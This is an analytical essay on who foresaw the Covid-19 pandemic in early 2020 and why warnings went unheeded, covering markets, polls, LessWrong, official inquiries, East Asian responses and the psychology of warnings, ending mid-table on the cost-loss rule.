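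Past outbreaks suggested that 10% or less was reasonable. During SARS, an index of Chinese shares fell 8.6% and then gained 14.7% in a month, according to *Pandemic or panic?*, and Brazilian shares recovered just as quickly from a small fall during the Zika outbreak. Even someone sure of a pandemic had no precedent for the crash. Baker and colleagues searched for the causes of large market movements since 1900 and found that no earlier epidemic, including the influenza of 1918, had hit American shares nearly as hard. According to *COVID-19 and financial market response in China*, they explain the difference by the fact that in 2020 governments restricted business and people stayed at home, in an economy that now depends mostly on services. The superforecasters, who made their 3% forecast the day after the record, were no more alarmed than investors.

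The size of the crash also makes investors' mistake look bigger than it was. Prices had recovered by August, which Choe and colleagues attribute partly to trillions of dollars in government and central bank aid. Nobody in February could have been sure that either the panic or the aid would come.

Still, the shares of hotels, restaurants and similar businesses suggest that investors were too calm. Ramelli and Wagner found that these shares kept pace with the market until 21 February, then fell further than those of any other industry. If investors had seen even a modest chance of an epidemic that kept Americans at home, these shares should already have been lagging. Investors reacted sharply only after Italy sealed off its northern towns, when the virus was already spreading in several countries.

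A well-timed bet doesn't prove that someone foresaw the virus, either. In November 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hedge fund Bridgewater had bet more than $1 billion that markets would fall by March. Markets did fall, but the report appeared more than five weeks before Wuhan announced its first cases.

### What the public thought and bought

Many ordinary people were worried early. A Morning Consult poll from 24 to 26 January found that 37% of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. Around the same time, shops in New York and several other North American cities sold out of masks.

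People often worried more about others than about themselves, though. In an Ipsos poll on 27 and 28 January, 49% of Canadians thought the virus was a threat to the world, but only 16% thought it was a threat to themselves and their families. In early February, 56% of Americans were concerned about spread in their country, while 55% were not too concerned about their own community, according to PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans think novel coronavirus is a real threat, poll says*. Being concerned also takes no effort. The Morning Consult respondents reported high concern about Ebola and Zika too, although less than about the coronavirus, so some of the 37% would probably have been concerned about any outbreak.

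Ramelli and Wagner show that Google searches for the virus peaked at the end of January, then fell and did not surge again until the last week of February. In the middle of that lull, AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) found that people were more worried about catching flu than the coronavirus. KFF's *Most Americans are Concerned That There Will Be a Major Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reports a poll that ended before share prices fell on 24 February. In that poll, 55% of Americans were concerned about a major outbreak in the US, but majorities of both parties' supporters thought the government was doing enough to prevent one.

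People who bought masks in January were ahead of official advice, since health agencies were telling the public not to bother, though some buyers may have been sending masks to relatives in China. Most people who stocked up on food were not ahead of official advice. On 25 February Messonnier asked Americans to prepare for severe disruption, although *Coronavirus* (Greenberg, 2020) noted that day that CDC still recommended no specific steps. Hawaii's health department soon told residents to keep two weeks of emergency supplies, as *How to prepare for the coronavirus* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that week. On 26 February Patty Hajdu, the Canadian minister who had called the risk extremely low a month earlier, advised people to stockpile food and medicine.

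The rush came a few days later. On 29 February PBS described shoppers emptying a Costco store in Oregon. The store ran out of toilet paper for the first time in its history. By 3 March there were similar reports from California, Seattle and Ontario. So the public worried before officials told them to, but mostly prepared afterwards.

### Did LessWrong call the pandemic early?

LessWrong is a website where people discuss how to reason better, and its users often call themselves rationalists. Many of them also warn about AI, and some people cite their response to Covid-19 in early 2020 as a reason to trust their judgement.

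Falkovich was already making the claim in *Seeing the Smoke*. The title refers to a 1960s experiment in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others present seemed unconcerned. On 17 February Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, asked on Twitter how markets should react to a looming pandemic. According to Falkovich, most people who answered thought investors should be panicking, but then decided to trust the market over themselves. Falkovich eventually sold 10% of his shares and bought respirators and beans. If he sold near the peak, he avoided losing about 3.4% of the value of all his shares by 23 March. He credited rationality with teaching him to react.

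Within weeks, a LessWrong user checked the claim against the site's archive in *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* The user found only six posts about the virus up to 20 February, one of them about washing hands. The number of posts jumped after 27 February, about a week after the stock market reacted.

In December 2025 a critic went further and called the claim a myth, after comparing the posts with what newspapers, health agencies and city governments were doing at the time. The table includes the main comparisons.

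| Date in 2020 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 January | American public | 37% very concerned about spread at home |
| 28 January | LessWrong | First discussion, a cautious thread on preparing |
| 2 February | New York Times | Reported that many experts thought a pandemic likely |
| 24 February | Investors | Sold shares heavily |
| 25 February | CDC | Told Americans to expect disruption |
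| 25 February | San Francisco | Declared an emergency |
| 27 February | Falkovich | Urged readers to prepare |
| 28 February | LessWrong | Carried Falkovich's post |

The critic also found a LessWrong discussion from 25 February about when a rationalist training organisation should cancel its workshops. The top answer was to wait until officials had confirmed spread in the United States and begun announcing measures such as school closures.

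Users of the site raised several objections to the 2020 count. One was that the number of posts is a poor measure of foresight, because the graph would look the same if someone had posted a perfect survival guide on 11 February and hundreds of people had asked questions later. One user had prepared early and warned friends but posted nothing, assuming that others could work it out from the same public facts. A hospital worker in Australia wrote that the site had been two or three days ahead of hospital managers in taking the virus seriously. Another user dated the crash from 24 February, which shortens the lag to a few days.

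Defenders also accused the critic of choosing convenient examples. The New York Times article was alarming, but many other reports that month were not. One reader who went back through the newspaper found about 85 articles on the virus from the first week of February and thought only two of them mattered for predicting a pandemic.

The best evidence for the defence is a few individual statements from January. On 26 January, after several hours of research, Matthew Barnett posted *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. He put the chance that the outbreak would kill over 50 million people within a year at more than 2%, and urged readers to prepare. The death toll did not reach that level, but even a small chance that it would was reason enough to act.

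The replies under his post show how divided the community was. One reader offered to bet $100 at even odds that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 in 2020, and made the bet with a friend on 30 January. Within days he thought he would probably lose. Another estimated that 1 person in 67 worldwide would die. A third correctly bet £500 against £50 that that estimate was at least ten times too high.

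The most prominent person the defenders cite is Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister. In 2021 he credited rationalist bloggers with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. If he is right, the bloggers were useful because they got the warning to someone who could act on it. But Cummings already read rationalist writing, so his statement shows whom he listened to, and other people may have said the same things earlier. By mid-March 2020, more than 200 scientists were publicly demanding stricter measures in Britain.

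In April 2020, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher active in effective altruism, thought that many people in the movement had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in recognising the danger, especially compared with other non-experts. But he was scathing about much of what they said next, because they rediscovered textbook epidemiology and confidently recommended measures without reading the research.

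Some individuals in this community were early, and Barnett was very early. The evidence does not show that the community as a whole was ahead of other worried people who followed the news.

### How to check a claim of foresight

The dispute lasted so long partly because each side was measuring something different. Checking a claim to have reacted early requires knowing when each statement was made and whether it mentioned the virus, put a probability on disaster or told people to prepare. The dates can also be wrong. The 2020 count put LessWrong's first thread on 20 January, but a reader pointed out that it had appeared on the 28th, after cases had doubled several more times.

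The next step is to count the members who were calm or wrong as well as those who were right, because in a large group somebody will nearly always have been early. Suppose that 100 people write regularly on a website and that each has a 3% chance of raising the alarm at any new outbreak, whatever the evidence. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single early post is therefore very weak evidence about the group, though it may be stronger evidence about its author.

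Nobody polled LessWrong's users, so we don't know whether they were more concerned in late January than Americans in general, a third of whom were very concerned. Falkovich's larger claim, that rationality teaches people to react, needs a stricter comparison, with equally educated people who had never read the site. One of his readers offered a simpler explanation, that people find it easier to dissent when they have friends who also dissent.

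The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) is one of the few attempts to compare dated statements by experts and outsiders. Barak went through tweets from 1 January to 14 February by an Imperial College research institute, the economist Robin Hanson and the columnist Ross Douthat, who had written that alarmists on Twitter were more reliable than health officials. The institute was tweeting about the virus before 20 January and estimated its reproduction number at 2.6 on 25 January. Hanson saw in early February that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets up to 13 February that experts had not already made available. Douthat had not tweeted about it. Three accounts are too few to settle whether experts or outsiders did better, and Imperial was among the quickest institutions in the world.

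False alarms are the hardest part to count because people rarely keep a list of their own. Barnett later wrote that his post was the only time he had publicly asked people to take an impending disaster very seriously. If so, he had raised no false alarms. That is a better record than that of someone who warns about every outbreak, but it is based on only one warning.

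## What official inquiries found

Official inquiries can often establish what a government knew in early 2020, not just what people said in posts and tweets, because investigators obtain minutes and emails and question ministers under oath. The international and British inquiries both concluded that governments knew enough to act in February and that most of them wasted the month.

### Why February was a lost month

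The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its findings on 12 May 2021, after eight months' work. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. It concluded that WHO's emergency declaration of 30 January 2020 should have set off a worldwide response but didn't, and it called February "a lost month of opportunity".

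The problem still looked small to most governments. According to the Independent Panel, WHO's Director-General reported on 4 February that 24 countries outside China had a total of 176 confirmed cases. By the end of the month, 53 countries had cases, and a week later 93 did.

The declaration came with advice for governments, but it didn't oblige them to buy masks or start testing. WHO issues it under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires countries to share information about outbreaks. The panel thought the treaty slowed WHO down, and that WHO had been too cautious in January when it kept reporting that there was no definite evidence of the virus passing between people. The panel wanted officials to presume in future that any new respiratory disease spreads between people until somebody shows that it doesn't.

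A minister whose country had seven cases could see little harm in waiting. Closing schools or cancelling events would have caused immediate and obvious disruption, and if it had worked, nobody could have identified the people it saved. The harm from waiting did not show until infections led to hospital admissions, and the panel found that many governments acted only when their hospitals were filling with desperately ill patients.

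A few governments acted early. Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, Vietnam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of ministers on 22 January, a day before its first case. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early had fewer deaths per person. But it chose the countries because they had low, middling or high death rates, and working back from results makes it easy to find a pattern. New Zealand does not fit the pattern well. It confirmed its first case on 28 February, let the virus spread for most of March, and still did very well after a strict lockdown.

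### What British ministers knew, and when

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its second report in November 2025. The report covers decisions by the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement given on the day of publication, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late".

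The dates below come from the inquiry's report and evidence. Several also appear in World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet that quotes the report at length, and in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. COBR is the committee that handles national emergencies.

| Date in 2020 | What was known | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | The virus had spread beyond China | COBR discussed it |
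| 11 February | Imperial College published its first estimate of the death rate | Its modelling committee reported such estimates only after 1 March |
| 14–25 February | Italy found local spread and sealed off 11 towns | The Cabinet did not meet |
| 2 March | Dozens of countries had cases | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired COBR for the first time |
| 12 March | Attempts to contain the virus had failed | Asked people with a new cough or fever to stay at home |
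| 16 March | Imperial projected about 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything | Asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 20 March | Infections were still rising, by most estimates | Closed schools, pubs and restaurants |
| 23 March | Cases were doubling every three to four days, and London's intensive care units were due to fill within ten | Ordered a lockdown |

All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the "reasonable worst case", a planning scenario for how bad things could plausibly get. Officials in Northern Ireland had a briefing on the scenario by 17 February (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Extract of briefing from the Executive Office*).

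The name made the figure sound remote, but it was close to what textbook theory predicted. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people *z* who eventually catch a new virus with reproduction number *R* satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

With *R* = 2, the equation gives 80% of people infected, and Imperial's January estimate of *R* was 2.6. In February Imperial put the death rate at about 1% of infections. Anyone in government could have combined the 80% and the 1% to get about 530,000 deaths, close to the figure Imperial published a month later. The death rate was uncertain (Imperial's range ran from 0.5% to 4%), and the equation exaggerates the spread because it assumes that everyone mixes evenly. But even a quarter as many deaths would have justified urgent preparation.

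Ministers stayed calm partly because they thought the country was ready. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the prime minister's office unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and that his most senior official, Chris Wormald, failed to correct them. The inquiry concluded that this "obscured reality and need for more action". According to The Journal (2024), the inquiry's first report found the country's 2011 pandemic strategy outdated and too inflexible. An outside index of health security had also given reassurance in 2019, ranking Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States. The Independent Panel later found that such rankings bore no relation to how well countries contained the virus.

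The scientists also contributed to the delay. In a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial modeller complained that the government's modelling committee would not confirm a result until several independent groups had produced comparable estimates. That is good scientific practice, but it took almost three weeks. In early March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted there was a pandemic. The inquiry called this "the wrong approach", as Pym reported for the BBC. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had been wrong to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave, according to the BBC.

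Whether Johnson took an extended break in February 2020 is still disputed. He told the inquiry in December 2023 that he took no long holiday that month and worked throughout. The Independent later reported that official logs appear to show an extended break at Chevening, a government country house. Either way, the Cabinet did not meet for eleven days while Italy's outbreak came to light.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

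Hallett's most quoted finding is that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Several of these researchers, including Neil Ferguson, had also worked on Imperial's scenarios of March 2020.

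Knock and colleagues built a model of each of England's seven health regions and divided the population into 17 age groups, care home residents and care home staff. In the model, people catch the virus, become infectious, and then recover, go to hospital or die. A curve sets how easily people infect one another over time. They adjusted this curve and other settings until the model roughly matched the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and antibody surveys. They then moved the spring restrictions a week earlier and ran the model again.

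| Lockdown date | Modelled deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | – |
| 30 March | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Even if all the model's assumptions are right, its estimate of the lives saved by locking down a week earlier ranges from about 10,000 to 33,000. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier, because fewer people would have been immune.

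In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues used a much simpler method and got a larger estimate of the deaths avoided. They estimated that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before the measures took effect. At that rate, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week (1.21⁷), so acting a week earlier would have left about a quarter as many. They assumed that deaths would fall in proportion, which gives 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Two other models they cite gave 28,000 and 30,000.

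They also found that acting a week earlier could have cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35. Cases rose by 21% a day before the restrictions but fell by only about 4% a day during the lockdown, so each day of delay took about five days to undo. On these figures, ministers who waited to protect the economy would have made the damage to it worse.

The agreement among the four estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them assume that government measures caused the slowdown. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, tested that assumption by rebuilding Knock and colleagues' model. In the original, the transmission curve could bend on only 12 dates, mostly when the government announced or introduced a policy. The list omitted 20 March, when schools and pubs closed. The original model also gave the data little weight. For a day with 200 predicted deaths,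 it used a standard deviation of about 140, whereas chance alone would produce about 14.

Wood and Wit let the data determine when the curve bent and corrected two of the assumed delays. They found that the reproduction number had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown began. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, reached the same conclusion by working backwards from the dates of deaths. Wood and Wit wrote that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to calculate how many deaths a different lockdown date would have prevented. They thought milder measures had probably done more than Knock and colleagues supposed, but did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect.

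The inquiry's summary made the problem worse by stating that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this overstated the certainty. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 lives do not measure the effect of the lockdown alone. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding rested on all the evidence and still stood. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

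Humpherson's correction changes what the estimate can support. If infections were already falling by 23 March, then the advice of 16 March, the closures and people's own fear must have caused much of the fall, and giving that advice a week earlier would probably still have saved many lives. This fits Hallett's conclusion that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. But no model can establish how people would have responded to the same advice on 9 March, when the country had counted only 273 cases. People may have stayed at home a week later largely because they had seen the news from Italy and Britain's own deaths were rising. There is good evidence that acting earlier would have saved thousands of lives, but not that the number was 23,000 or that only a compulsory lockdown could have saved them.

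### How much of this is hindsight?

Dated documents reduce hindsight bias by showing what officials wrote before anyone knew the outcome, but they don't remove it. Investigators who search thousands of papers for warnings about the virus will find some, and those warnings will look more important than they did to a minister who was also reading about floods and trade talks that morning. The inquiries also didn't examine outbreaks in which ministers waited and turned out to be right, so their findings don't show how often waiting is a mistake.

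Surprise and lack of information can explain some of the delay in February and March 2020, but not the delay that autumn. By September, British ministers had far better data, more testing and experience of a first wave, and scientists had been predicting a second one for months. Hallett found that the four governments still repeated many of their mistakes, which she called "inexcusable". In England, ministers did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October and then had to impose a longer one on 5 November. Scotland quickly used strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

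### Whether the warnings were missing, vague or ignored in the United States

The United States never held a single national inquiry, and its congressional committees largely divided along party lines. Under Democratic control, the House subcommittee that had interviewed Nancy Messonnier and her colleagues blamed political interference with CDC. After Republicans won the House, their own subcommittee concluded in its final report, published in December 2024, that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan, that WHO had given in to Chinese pressure, that President Trump's travel restrictions had saved lives and that lockdowns had done more harm than good. The committees' interviews and documents are still useful, but their overall verdicts are weak evidence because each party investigated mainly what the other side, or foreigners, had done wrong.

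In December 2022, two other committees, both led by Democrats, published reports that looked more directly at the warnings. Staff of the Senate homeland security committee blamed years of underinvestment in preparedness and the Trump administration's slow response. The House intelligence committee found that the spy agencies had been slow to use their secret sources to gather information on the outbreak, although by February their warnings were much starker than anything the president was saying in public.

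Erik Dahl studies intelligence failures at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. His *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020) compares the pandemic with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and finds the same three problems in both.

The long-range warnings were plentiful but too general to act on. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence told Congress that the country was vulnerable to a pandemic, but in the same testimony he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. That October, Johns Hopkins University and its partners rehearsed the response to a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. No one could tell from any of this when to act or against what, just as general warnings about al-Qaeda had not revealed the plot to hijack four airliners.

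Specific information came late. Chinese officials held back reports from Wuhan for the first weeks, and few countries were testing widely. In September 2019 the US government had cut off funding for PREDICT, a programme that looked for dangerous animal viruses. Canada's automated system for spotting outbreaks seems not to have been active in the months before the pandemic. An intelligence official first briefed Trump on the virus on 23 January, and told him the good news was that it "did not appear that deadly".

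The third problem Dahl identifies is that leaders were unwilling to listen. His best evidence is a recorded call on 7 February, in which Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". The call shows that the warning had reached him. Trump later said that he had been trying to keep the country optimistic. Dahl thinks this problem was worse in 2020 than in 2001, but he points out that one president cannot explain why so many other countries and American states were slow.

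Before 2020 the warnings were too vague, and in the first three weeks of January important facts were missing. After that, the main problem was that people received clear enough warnings and did not act on them. The comparison with the September 11 attacks is weakest for this last period, because the FBI and CIA never put together the details of the hijackers' plan, whereas in February 2020 anyone could read the estimates of how fast the virus spread and how deadly it was.

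### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan acted on almost the same information that others dismissed. In the early hours of 31 December 2019, Lo Yi-chun, a deputy head of its disease control agency, read a post on a Taiwanese web forum relaying Li Wenliang's messages from Wuhan. That day Taiwan asked WHO and Chinese officials for more information, and its inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms.

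Taiwan had learned from SARS. In April 2003 officials in Taipei abruptly sealed a hospital with about a thousand people inside, and the disease spread among them. The following year Taiwan created a national command centre for epidemics, and changes to the law let the centre's head direct other ministries and take control of supplies.

South Korea learned from a more recent outbreak, in 2015, when one traveller brought home MERS. The virus infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. Doctors struggled to get patients tested, and officials refused to say which hospitals were affected. Parliament then let investigators trace infected people through phone and bank card records, and the government created a fast way to approve new tests in an emergency.

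| Date | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Began inspecting flights from Wuhan | – |
| 20 January 2020 | Activated its epidemic command centre | Confirmed its first case and raised its alert level |
| 21 January | Confirmed its first case | – |
| 24 January | Banned the export of surgical masks | – |
| 27 January | Linked health insurance records to travel records, so that doctors could see who had been to China | Asked test manufacturers to develop kits at once |
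| 4 February | – | Approved the first commercial kit |
| 6 February | Began rationing masks | – |

South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases within a day of each other. Two weeks later South Korea had a working commercial test, while the kits that CDC was about to send out were faulty. On 18 February doctors in the South Korean city of Daegu diagnosed a member of a large church, and within about two weeks the country had more than 5,000 cases. Early action had not kept the virus out, but South Korea could test over 10,000 people a day and trace the contacts of those infected. New cases peaked at about 900 a day at the end of February and fell to around 100 by the middle of March, without a national lockdown.

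By the end of 2020 Covid-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan and about 900 in South Korea, where the rate was roughly 17 per million people. In Britain it had killed more than 1,100 per million. Early action can't explain all of the gap. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals easily, though Britain is an island too. People in Taiwan and South Korea were also used to wearing masks. South Korean officials published patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to identify some of them, which many Europeans would have resisted.

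Still, both governments took most of these steps when they had few cases or none. Most of the steps, such as checking passengers on flights from one city and asking companies to make a test, would have cost little if the virus had faded. The governments needed a recent outbreak that had gone badly and officials who already had the power to act, but they did not need to be certain that a pandemic was coming.

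Experience with SARS was not enough to keep Canada prepared for another outbreak. SARS killed 44 people there, most of them in and around Toronto, and the judge who investigated the outbreak urged officials not to wait for scientific certainty before taking precautions. But in 2019 the federal government closed a warehouse in Regina and threw away about two million expired N95 masks.

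## Why warnings are discounted, and when to act on one

Taiwan and South Korea acted on figures that most other governments had also seen. Psychologists have run experiments on why people often do little after hearing a warning. Sometimes doing little is the right choice, and a simple calculation from weather forecasting helps show when.

### Seeing a curve as a straight line

In the second half of March 2020, American cases were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run during those weeks, each with more than 500 American adults, according to TherapyToronto. In the first, participants guessed how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the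 first three days and too low for the last two, so they did not simply think the outbreak was small. They underestimated its growth over the five days by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals.

Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake. In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short note explaining that cases were doubling every three days rather than rising at a steady pace. In the third, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Half of them also had to write down a number for every third day along the way, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's. In both experiments, the participants given the note or the steps also supported social distancing more.

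The evidence on distancing is weaker than the evidence on growth. Lammers and colleagues report p-values of 0.019 and 0.024 but not how much support for distancing differed. Chance alone would produce differences as large as theirs about one time in fifty. Agreeing with distancing in a questionnaire is also easier than staying at home. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to correct exponential growth bias by explaining it. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their explanations worked because people cared about the virus and had watched it spread in other countries. If so, the same explanations might have had less effect in January, when they would have been most useful.

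### Staying because others stay

Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of 24 people who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and kept writing, only one person in ten did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as the people who sat alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

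Those are small samples, but a larger experiment found much the same. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, by setting off a fire alarm during a dull task. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 walked to the exit, compared with 9 of the 50 who were with a bystander who ignored the alarm and 38 of the 50 who were with one who walked out. The passive bystander had less influence in the virtual room.

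Participants' ratings of the danger afterwards did not differ reliably between the three groups. The bystander may therefore have changed what people did without much changing how dangerous they thought the situation was.

Psychologists have found similar results in many other emergencies. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, against less than 53% in groups. But the effect depends on the situation. *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, reports an experiment in which participants became aware of a man growing violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

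So other people's calm seems to matter most when the danger is unclear, as it was to a resident of Milan in early February 2020. These experiments can't show how much it mattered there, because they lasted only a few minutes and the participants couldn't look anything up. It can be reasonable to learn from calm people, because they may know something. The people on Twitter who decided to trust the stock market over their own worries reasoned this way. But if fifty people are each calm only because the others are, their calm is no more evidence than one person's opinion.

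### Earlier false alarms

Fauci argued that health agencies lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a disaster. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this idea with a game. Students played the manager of a road company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computerised adviser told most of them when to salt. For some students, it recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and 68% of those recommendations were false alarms. For others, the threshold was 40%, which cut the share of false alarms to 53%.

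As false alarms became rarer, the students' average trust rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. They made their worst decisions with the most cautious adviser and followed the advice most closely when the cut-off was 20 or 30%. Moving the cut-off from 20 to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

Telling students the probability of frost helped more. Students without advice made choices with an average expected cost of $1,084 a night. Advice based on the 20% cut-off lowered that to $1,050, and adding the probability lowered it to $991. Following the advice every night would have cost $920. The students were about 19 years old and had only a few real dollars at stake. Every adviser was wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source that is usually right.

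About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by area. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

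That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. Black and Ashley (2011) point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and had no direct evidence that people had stopped believing warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

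Surveys of what people did have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, used a survey of 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But they didn't believe false alarms were any more common than people elsewhere did, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have discouraged them. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people protected themselves. People who believed false alarms were common reported taking more precautions.

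People sometimes stop listening to warnings after repeated false alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State that has had a series of them. Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". But those alarms went off when there was no danger, which is different from warning of a real danger that did not arrive. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, because openness can reduce scepticism after a false alarm.

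Fauci's concern therefore has some support, though less than officials tend to assume. Failing to warn can also lower trust. Lim and colleagues cite research in which trust in the National Weather Service fell after forecasters missed tornadoes, as it did after false alarms.

### Warnings that lose their force on the way

A warning has to reach officials in a usable form before they can act on it. In an interview for *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026), Nikki Ikani, who studies warnings at Leiden University, says that the first alerts often come from people such as doctors and engineers, and that officials then soften them and bundle them with other information until they lose their urgency. She gives the example of two British pandemic exercises in 2016, Alice and Cygnus. The reports stated bluntly that the country was poorly prepared and relied too much on old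 plans for flu, but planners went on expecting flu.

Messages don't always get weaker on the way up. David Sencer's warning about swine flu in 1976 became more alarming as it went.

The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* puts some of the blame on the people who give warnings. Those who predicted a pandemic before 2020 rarely said how deadly it would be or roughly when it might come, and they proposed few measures. The article sensibly recommends stating probabilities and suggesting a solution along with the problem. But it also recommends banning words such as "might" and "could", which is bad advice because it would be false to say that a disaster with a 10% chance of happening will happen.

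The article also recommends adding as much detail as possible, because detail makes a threat seem more likely. It cites research by Daniel Kahneman in which people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was likelier than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. That is impossible, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Vivid detail may get a minister's attention partly because it encourages this mistake.

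### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss of *D*. A precaution costs *C* and would prevent *L* of that loss if the disaster came. Someone who does nothing can expect to lose *pD* on average. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain and can expect to lose *p*(*D* − *L*) on top of that. Acting is cheaper when

*C* + *p*(*D* − *L*) < *pD*

which simplifies to

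*C* < *pL*

This is the cost-loss rule. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *C*/*L*, the lowest probability at which the precaution is worthwhile. In the road-salting game this threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20%, so a good manager salts the roads on many nights when frost is unlikely.

Few people seem to think this way without help. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above one in six, or about 17%. Of 155 students who saw the chance of frost each night, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Students who named a cut-off set it far too high, at between 27 and 31% on average. When the chance was only just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Seeing probabilities improved decisions overall, but a chance of around 20% apparently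 made some students think that frost wouldn't happen.

The rule can justify one precaution against a danger but not another. Suppose a city has a 3% chance of a severe epidemic that would do $10 billion of harm if nobody prepared. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented if the epidemic comes | 3% of that harm | Worth it at 3%? | Worth it above |
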